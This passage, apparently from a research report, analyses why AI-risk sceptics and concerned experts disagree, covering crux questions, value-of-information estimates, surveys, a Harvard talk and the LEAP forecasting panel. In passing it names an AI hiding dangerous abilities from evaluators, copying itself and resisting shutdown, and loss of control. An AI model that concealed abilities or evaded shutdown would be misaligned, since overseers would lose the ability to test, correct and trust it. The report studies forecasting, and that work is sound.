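| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
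| There is a theoretical solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accept | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
| AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% | 0.3% | 1% |

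The groups remain far apart when they assume the same event, though they did expect different things. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities in the first row, the medians are 25% and 1%. That reduces the ratio between the groups from 250 to 25 but barely changes the gap in percentage points.

That question was nevertheless the best shared crux, the most promising one for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. By the report's estimate, the answer would narrow the gap between Blake and Yael, the pair in the earlier worked example, from 22.7 points to an expected 21.48. The expected effect was much larger for some pairs, such as a sceptic with the alias Flint, who gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant who gave it 55%. The answer should remove about 23% of their disagreement.

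The sceptics had little interest in the question mostly because they were confident the answer would be no. When Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the question's value of information (VOI) for the sceptics using the concerned group's probability of a yes, the median rose about 120-fold. A sceptic with the alias Kim would raise their forecast from 0.02% to 5% if evaluators found these abilities.

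Ume, a concerned participant, would take the finding as good news and lower the probability of catastrophe from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system capable enough to pass the test would probably be clever enough to hide its abilities, so one that displayed them would probably be aligned.

Apart from this question, the concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technology and AI systems visibly seeking power. Six events had no value for the median member of either group, including US economic growth averaging 4% a year, a legal requirement to test AI systems before release, and AI systems writing published review articles and popular apps. Participants mostly didn't think such events were very informative about catastrophe, though people often discuss them as signs of where AI is heading.

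### Waiting for one's peers

Among questions resolving by 2030, the one with the highest median value of information (VOI) for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, this was whether alignment researchers would halve their estimates, which had 2.4% of the maximum VOI for the median concerned participant and none for the median sceptic. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would become worried, which had 1.15% of the maximum for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant.

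Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only if important new evidence had appeared. They don't think participants were planning to follow the crowd. The assumption is sensible, but it doesn't identify the evidence. It is also slightly circular for the sceptics, because most of them are superforecasters from the tournament and the question was about that group, so they were partly predicting their own views.

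The sceptics' result is also fragile because it rests on only seven forecasts. The institute discarded four sets of contradictory answers to this question across the two groups, more than for any other question.

The ten-minute forecasts deserve particular caution. One question was about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant's risk estimate, if this happened, rose to 37% in the ten-minute version but was 17% in the hour-long version, lower than the group's starting point. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some people evidently pictured a world losing control of AI, while others pictured a world that had received a useful warning.

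The institute also asked about events one at a time. Several events together might explain much more of the disagreement than any one alone, so the study shows only that no single question it included was enough. The conditional-trees project later filled part of this gap by asking superforecasters about four events jointly.

### The next thousand years

Differences over the longer term explain more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, but they disagreed about what would follow.

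The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. In follow-up calls and written reasons, sceptics attributed the delay to the possibility that some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots might lag far behind software. They also thought societies might decline to use powerful AI widely, because of its cost or a deliberate decision. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

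A participant suggested asking about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a longer period. The outcomes were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives the median probability that at least one would happen in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
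| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The report's near-agreement comes from the last row, where the median is 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics' other three medians add up to 39.6% rather than 30%, because medians from different people need not be consistent with each other. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups put similar total probabilities on bad outcomes but spread them differently over time.

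The groups may also have had different outcomes in mind. The survey asked about each outcome separately only for the period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 12% for AI deliberately causing extinction and 3% for AI causing it by accident. The sceptics' medians were 0.02% and 0.01%. The sceptics put most of their probability on people living miserable lives, with 4% for human misuse of AI and 2.5% for other causes such as misaligned systems. If sceptics expected an oppressive surveillance state in 2300 and the concerned group expected extinction in 2060, their totals could match even if they agreed on little about AI.

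Participants estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher probability than every sceptic. Within both groups, participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of an AI catastrophe. Ten said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference.

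Vincent and Stella, both concerned, illustrate the split. Vincent would go to 60% if the growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because AI able to transform the economy would probably also be able to destroy the world. Stella would go to 1% if it happened and 19.8% if it didn't. She had noticed that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so a yes would mean people had learned to control very powerful systems. Their disagreement is partly about AI, but it may also reflect how closely each read the question.

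### Different starting points

The fourth explanation is that the groups disagree about more than AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time, while concerned participants tended to start from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

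These starting points affected how people built their arguments. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities to get a low chance of extinction, while concerned participants list the things that must go right for humanity to survive and get a low chance of survival. Three sceptics named the long chain of necessary steps as their main disagreement with the concerned group. The same dispute arose over Carlsmith's premises, but here the participants could see which chain each of them had started with.

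The groups also weighed theoretical arguments differently. Blake mentioned past alarms about overpopulation and the Y2K computer bug, which sounded well reasoned but turned out wrong. Concerned participants replied that historical comparisons are a poor guide to something as new as AI more capable than people.

One narrower disagreement in the written exchanges was about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Sceptics pointed to places such as Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in northern Canada that can be reached only by air or sea. Concerned participants answered that an advanced AI could first change the world so that few people lived out of reach.

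The other was about how well society would respond. One sceptic, James, compared people to an immune system that reacts to each harm. He said his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high, and he expected them to act on their worry. He thought their forecasts might be high partly because of people like him. If he is right, the two camps could hold similar beliefs about the technology and still give different probabilities.

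The evidence that worldviews cause the disagreement is weaker than the evidence that they accompany it. The institute did not measure worldviews and relied on what its staff noticed in participants' reasoning. A proper test would be to check whether the same people divide in the same way over another speculative risk, which the report lists as future work.

In a comment under *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive writes that superforecasters and experts have so far been "relatively aligned" on how AI affects biological and cybersecurity risks. That fits the idea that general outlook matters most where there is least evidence, although the studies of those risks asked different questions.

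### What the study can't settle

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. It also looked for good communicators, and people with less patience for the other side might have changed their views even less. With eleven people in each group, replacing one person could noticeably change a median or the ranking of a crux.

The sceptical and concerned groups also differed almost completely in profession. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, while the concerned group consisted of domain experts. Any other difference between the groups, such as how much they trusted theory, could therefore come from how generalist forecasters work rather than from scepticism about AI. Sceptical machine-learning researchers might have had quite different cruxes.

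Open Philanthropy provided funding, and its staff also recommended participants who were concerned about AI risk and reading for the sceptics. Panels of its researchers were to decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This does not show that the results are biased in a particular direction, but the sceptics mostly encountered one community's arguments for worry, and other people worry about AI for other reasons.

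The small movement is hard to interpret because there was no control group. Suppose eleven similar people had followed the news that spring without joining the project. If their median had also fallen from 25% to 20%, the project would have had no visible effect on the concerned group's median. If their median had stayed at 25%, discussion might have had more effect than participants thought. The only available evidence is participants' own explanations, which mostly point to outside events.

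The definition of catastrophe required extreme harm but only a loose causal link to AI. An event counted only if it caused human extinction or, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. "Caused by AI" meant only that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without AI developments after 2022. When forecasting a less extreme disaster with the same rule about causes, Blake remarked that AI would be so widespread by 2100 that almost anything short of an asteroid strike would probably involve it.

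Part of the gap comes from this severity. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were still far apart, at 32% and 1%. Blake thought the disagreement should make no difference to policy, because a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such an event were both far too high.

### The crux questions and the 2030 deadline

Almost all the crux questions run until 2030, and some may matter little to the participants whatever the answer. One was whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems.

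The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%, but neither side expected the answer to matter much. The question's VOI was zero for the median sceptic and 0.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. By their own forecasts, even a yes would barely change their disagreement about catastrophe.

The participants might not react as they predicted. In 2023, concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three then lowered theirs because of the growing response to AI. The institute would have to ask the 22 participants again to find out whether events since 2023 have changed anyone's mind.

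People could also read the same test report in 2027 and disagree about whether it settles the crux question about dangerous autonomous abilities. The answer is yes only if evaluators find all three abilities, in the real world or a close simulation, so a model that can copy itself but is easy to shut down doesn't count. Evaluators decide what counts as success, and the question doesn't specify how hard anyone must try to shut the system down. One sceptic expected that a model might meet the conditions in an underwhelming way.

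Most of the narrowing of disagreement that the institute expects from this question would come from a no, which would reassure the concerned group. A no can't arrive until the deadline at the end of 2030, though a yes could come at any time before then.

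## What moves estimates of AI risk: arguments, information or events

Three concerned participants in the 2023 project lowered their estimates mainly because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, so they might have lowered them without joining the project. Evidence from outside the institute's two projects can help show whether people usually change their minds because they learn new concepts, hear someone argue a case, or see what happens in the world. These causes overlap, since a talk that argues a case also teaches facts, and most people hear about events from someone with an opinion on them.

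### What experts know about AI safety

The main evidence on whether information moves estimates is the survey in which Field found two clusters of belief among people with AI training. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The others included about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from a safety fellowship in Cambridge. The 111 who responded rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. They also rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field based these statements on objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts.

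People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the links were weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Instrumental convergence was also better known than Field's abstract suggests. The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little about it.

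Knowledge may make people worry, or worry may lead them to read more, but their jobs could also explain both. Safety researchers need to know these concepts, and few people who think the risks are overstated would choose that career. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, but they could still account for most of the correlation. If being a safety researcher correlates at 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, these seven people would produce an overall correlation of about −0.2, even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else's views.

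The survey also measured knowledge of one side's ideas, which may correlate with belief even when the ideas are false. People who know the vocabulary of astrology, for example, are probably more likely to believe in it. And Field found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning. If the correlation between safety knowledge and concern shows that learning about safety makes people more worried, this one should show that learning about machine learning makes them less worried.

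To separate these explanations, researchers have to randomly assign who learns what. Field tried this on a small scale by randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, the technologist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article on AI misuse that didn't mention extinction. When respondents rated the nine statements again, they were slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The warnings had about as little effect as the *WIRED* article.

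Field takes this as a sign that experts have firm worldviews. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, comparing only the final ratings would have had a good chance of showing a significant difference between two readings only if they differed by about a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the reading is more sensitive, but the experiment could still easily have missed a modest effect.

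A better experiment would recruit machine-learning researchers who know little about AI safety and randomly assign half to take a month-long course on it immediately and half to take it six months later. Everyone would estimate the probability of AI catastrophe at the start, after the first course and just before the second. If knowledge raises concern, the first group's estimates should rise compared with the second's. If concerned people seek out knowledge instead, the course should make little difference, but those most worried at the start should read the most on their own. A third group could study the best sceptical arguments, which would show whether people respond to knowledge in general or to whichever case they hear.

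### An hour of argument at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured the effect of a longer and livelier argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and others. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

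About 180 people attended the event, and the researchers could match the responses of 89 who completed the same anonymous survey before and after it. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction or disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which the paper summarizes as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

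The table groups the changes by how much people said they knew about the arguments before that day. It leaves out the one person who knew nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

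The most likely reason for this pattern is that the experts had already heard the arguments. The paper suggests they may also have been better able to judge Kestin's objections. But only two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance.

The event changed beliefs but did not bring newcomers and experts closer together. Beforehand, people's familiarity with the subject had no significant relationship with their estimates. Afterwards, people more familiar with the subject gave lower estimates, the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey. The two samples were very different, since Field surveyed mostly working researchers, while the Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that knowledge generally makes people more worried.

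The surveys were only about an hour apart, so outside news is very unlikely to explain the change. Social pressure is a more plausible alternative, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was also a co-author of the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than those who answered both, the results overstate the average effect. The organizers asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who found the talk revealing may have decided that they had known very little before, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts.

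Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and most among people who had known little. The paper treats the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as evidence that people updated their beliefs. That is probably right, but a persuasive and misleading talk could have the same effect. The survey didn't ask for reasons, so its results don't show whether newcomers corrected a mistake or trusted a confident speaker. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning half of an audience to hear an equally skilled sceptic instead. If newcomers who heard the sceptic lowered their estimates as much as newcomers who heard the original talk raised theirs, both groups would mostly be following the speaker.

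### Nine months of AI progress

Studying the effect of events takes longer, and it works best when researchers keep asking the same people, which many repeated surveys don't do. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues and the 2022 survey from only two, so a change in the answers could come from a change in who answered.

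The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) avoids much of this problem. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began monthly surveys in June 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts in the first three waves. The experts' forecasts differed little by field. Of 408 comparisons between fields, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

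In the first wave, in summer 2025, and again in the eighth, in April and May 2026, the panel forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The panel used a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. This question was separate from the one about progress scenarios, whose results the institute had to correct. The table gives the mean level each group expected, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

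| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The figures for these two groups cover the 264 people who answered both times, so new recruits can't explain the change. Simple conformity also seems unlikely to explain it, because both averages rose, whereas the experts' average would have fallen if the groups had only been moving towards each other.

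Participants revised their forecasts in different directions over the nine months, which the averages don't show. About 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some of this may be noise, since people's answers to a difficult question will vary somewhat over nine months even if nothing has happened.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, LEAP panelist Todd (2026) compares his own and other people's predictions with what happened and explains why his forecasts changed. After joining LEAP in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, so he had often forecast a result halfway between the old trend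 and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, at a steady rate of improvement, going from 10% to 20% on a test may take no longer than going from 2% to 4%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

In this case, events exposed specific errors that Todd could identify and fix. He also found that superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts had, which may be why the superforecasters revised their forecasts more. The public had also badly underestimated AI but hardly changed its forecasts, perhaps because few people follow test results and so most didn't know their predictions had failed.

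By spring 2026, the superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. Their median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. In the first three waves, the experts usually expected faster progress when the groups differed, although the questions were not the same.

### Forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

Forecasters can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to kill people. In the eighth wave, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

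In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about catastrophe. The question used the usual threshold of more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and required AI to be the direct cause. The table combines the experts' medians from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) with those from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) for a question that made no assumption about progress.

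| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers are also predictions about how the experts will react to events. Someone with exactly these estimates should go from 5% to about 10% if they learn in 2030 that progress has been rapid, or to about 2% if they learn it has been slow. The institute could ask the same people again in 2030 to check whether their estimates changed as they predicted.

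In their written explanations, worried and unworried forecasters agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity had died. Carlsmith's reviewers had disagreed about this too, so the newer evidence about AI hasn't settled it.

Panelists also drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold a model called Mythos. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Some forecasters took Anthropic's decision as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in soon. Others argued that governments don't need to act when companies restrain themselves.

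The ninth wave is already partly out of date. In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." In the 2023 project, one of the concerned group's best cruxes was whether leading alignment researchers would become much less worried. Christiano's statement is evidence in the other direction, although it is only one person's view and doesn't include a number.

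### Whether experts and superforecasters now agree

The institute's summary of the ninth wave doesn't give the superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe, but it does give their median for a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the probability of this at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters therefore don't dismiss harm from AI, but most of their old disagreement with experts was about much larger disasters. A high forecast for the smaller disaster is consistent with a very low one for AI killing 800 million people.

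In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. LEAP's median expert now gives 5%. If the superforecasters' median were still 2.13%, the experts' median would have fallen from 5.6 times theirs to 2.3 times. That could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because the two groups of experts differ. The 2022 figure came from 30 AI experts who had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists. The wording about AI's causal role may also have affected the answers.

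The gap has narrowed for AI's expected impact by 2040, but it is still unknown whether it has narrowed for catastrophe. The most direct way to find out would be to ask the tournament's participants the original question again. Asking LEAP's experts and superforecasters both versions of the question would also show how much the wording matters.

### Separating the effect of a method from the effect of events

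Suppose Ana puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 2%. They join a three-month discussion, during which independent testers publish a reassuring result about a new AI system. By the end, Ana has lowered her estimate to 8% and Ben is still at 2%. The estimates alone don't show why Ana lowered hers. If the test result persuaded her, the two agree more closely because of evidence about AI, and a worse result would probably have raised her estimate. If she felt uncomfortable being so far from the rest of the group, she might have lowered it whatever the testers found. The discussion could also have given her a good reason to change it, perhaps by showing her that she had misread the question.

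A control group can show what would have happened without the discussion. Researchers could recruit 200 experts, randomly assign half to a discussion from January to April, and have the other half start theirs in April. The table gives invented results for the gap between the median worried expert and the median sceptic in each group.

| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion from January to April | 20 points | 12 points | 11 points |
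| Discussion from April to July | 20 points | 17 points | 10 points |

Both halves follow the same news. Between January and April, the gap shrinks by 3 points among the experts who are waiting and by 8 points among those in the discussion, so the discussion accounts for about 5 points. Between April and July, the gap shrinks by 7 points in the half now holding its discussion and by 1 point in the other, an effect of about 6 points. The first half's gap has not widened again by July, so the effect of its discussion has lasted at least three months. In practice, many AI safety researchers know each other, so those in the discussion may pass on its arguments to people who are still waiting, which would make the discussion look less effective than it was.

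Researchers can also isolate the influence of the group's numbers by recording each person's estimate and reasons before showing them anyone else's. Suppose Ana, who gave 20% last time, now writes 15% and says a new safety law has reassured her. She then sees that this round's group median is 5% and changes her answer to 8%. Seeing the median probably caused the 7-point drop, but it can't have caused the earlier 5-point drop. Her stated reason for that earlier drop might still be a rationalization, but she can't have invented it to justify moving toward this round's median.

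LEAP has no such separation for the impact question, because the institute published the first results long before it repeated the question. Some superforecasters may have raised their forecasts partly because they knew the experts' were higher. Taking part in regular surveys could also have changed how panelists think about AI. To test for the first effect, the institute could keep the results of some questions private until it has asked those questions twice. To test for the second, it could keep a random group of recruits out of the surveys until the second round. If their answers matched those of the regular panelists, taking part probably made little difference.

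Researchers can give the same language model the same question with and without a particular news story, which they can't do with a person. This shows how the story affects the model's forecast, though people may react differently. The comparison works only if the model stays the same. In September 2026, the forecast in the institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The Outlook uses the four highest-scoring eligible models, so its forecast could change because of news or because a new model has replaced an old one.

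Events should also affect the people they surprise most, and LEAP already has the data to check this. In 2025, its experts estimated the probability that AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter said 30% or less, and another quarter said 81% or more. In September 2026, as Todd notes, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems. If events drive revisions, the doubtful quarter should now change their other forecasts about AI more than the confident quarter, and more of them should mention the result in their reasons. Very low forecasts tend to rise a little when people answer again, even without news, so the institute would need to compare these revisions with the drift between earlier waves.
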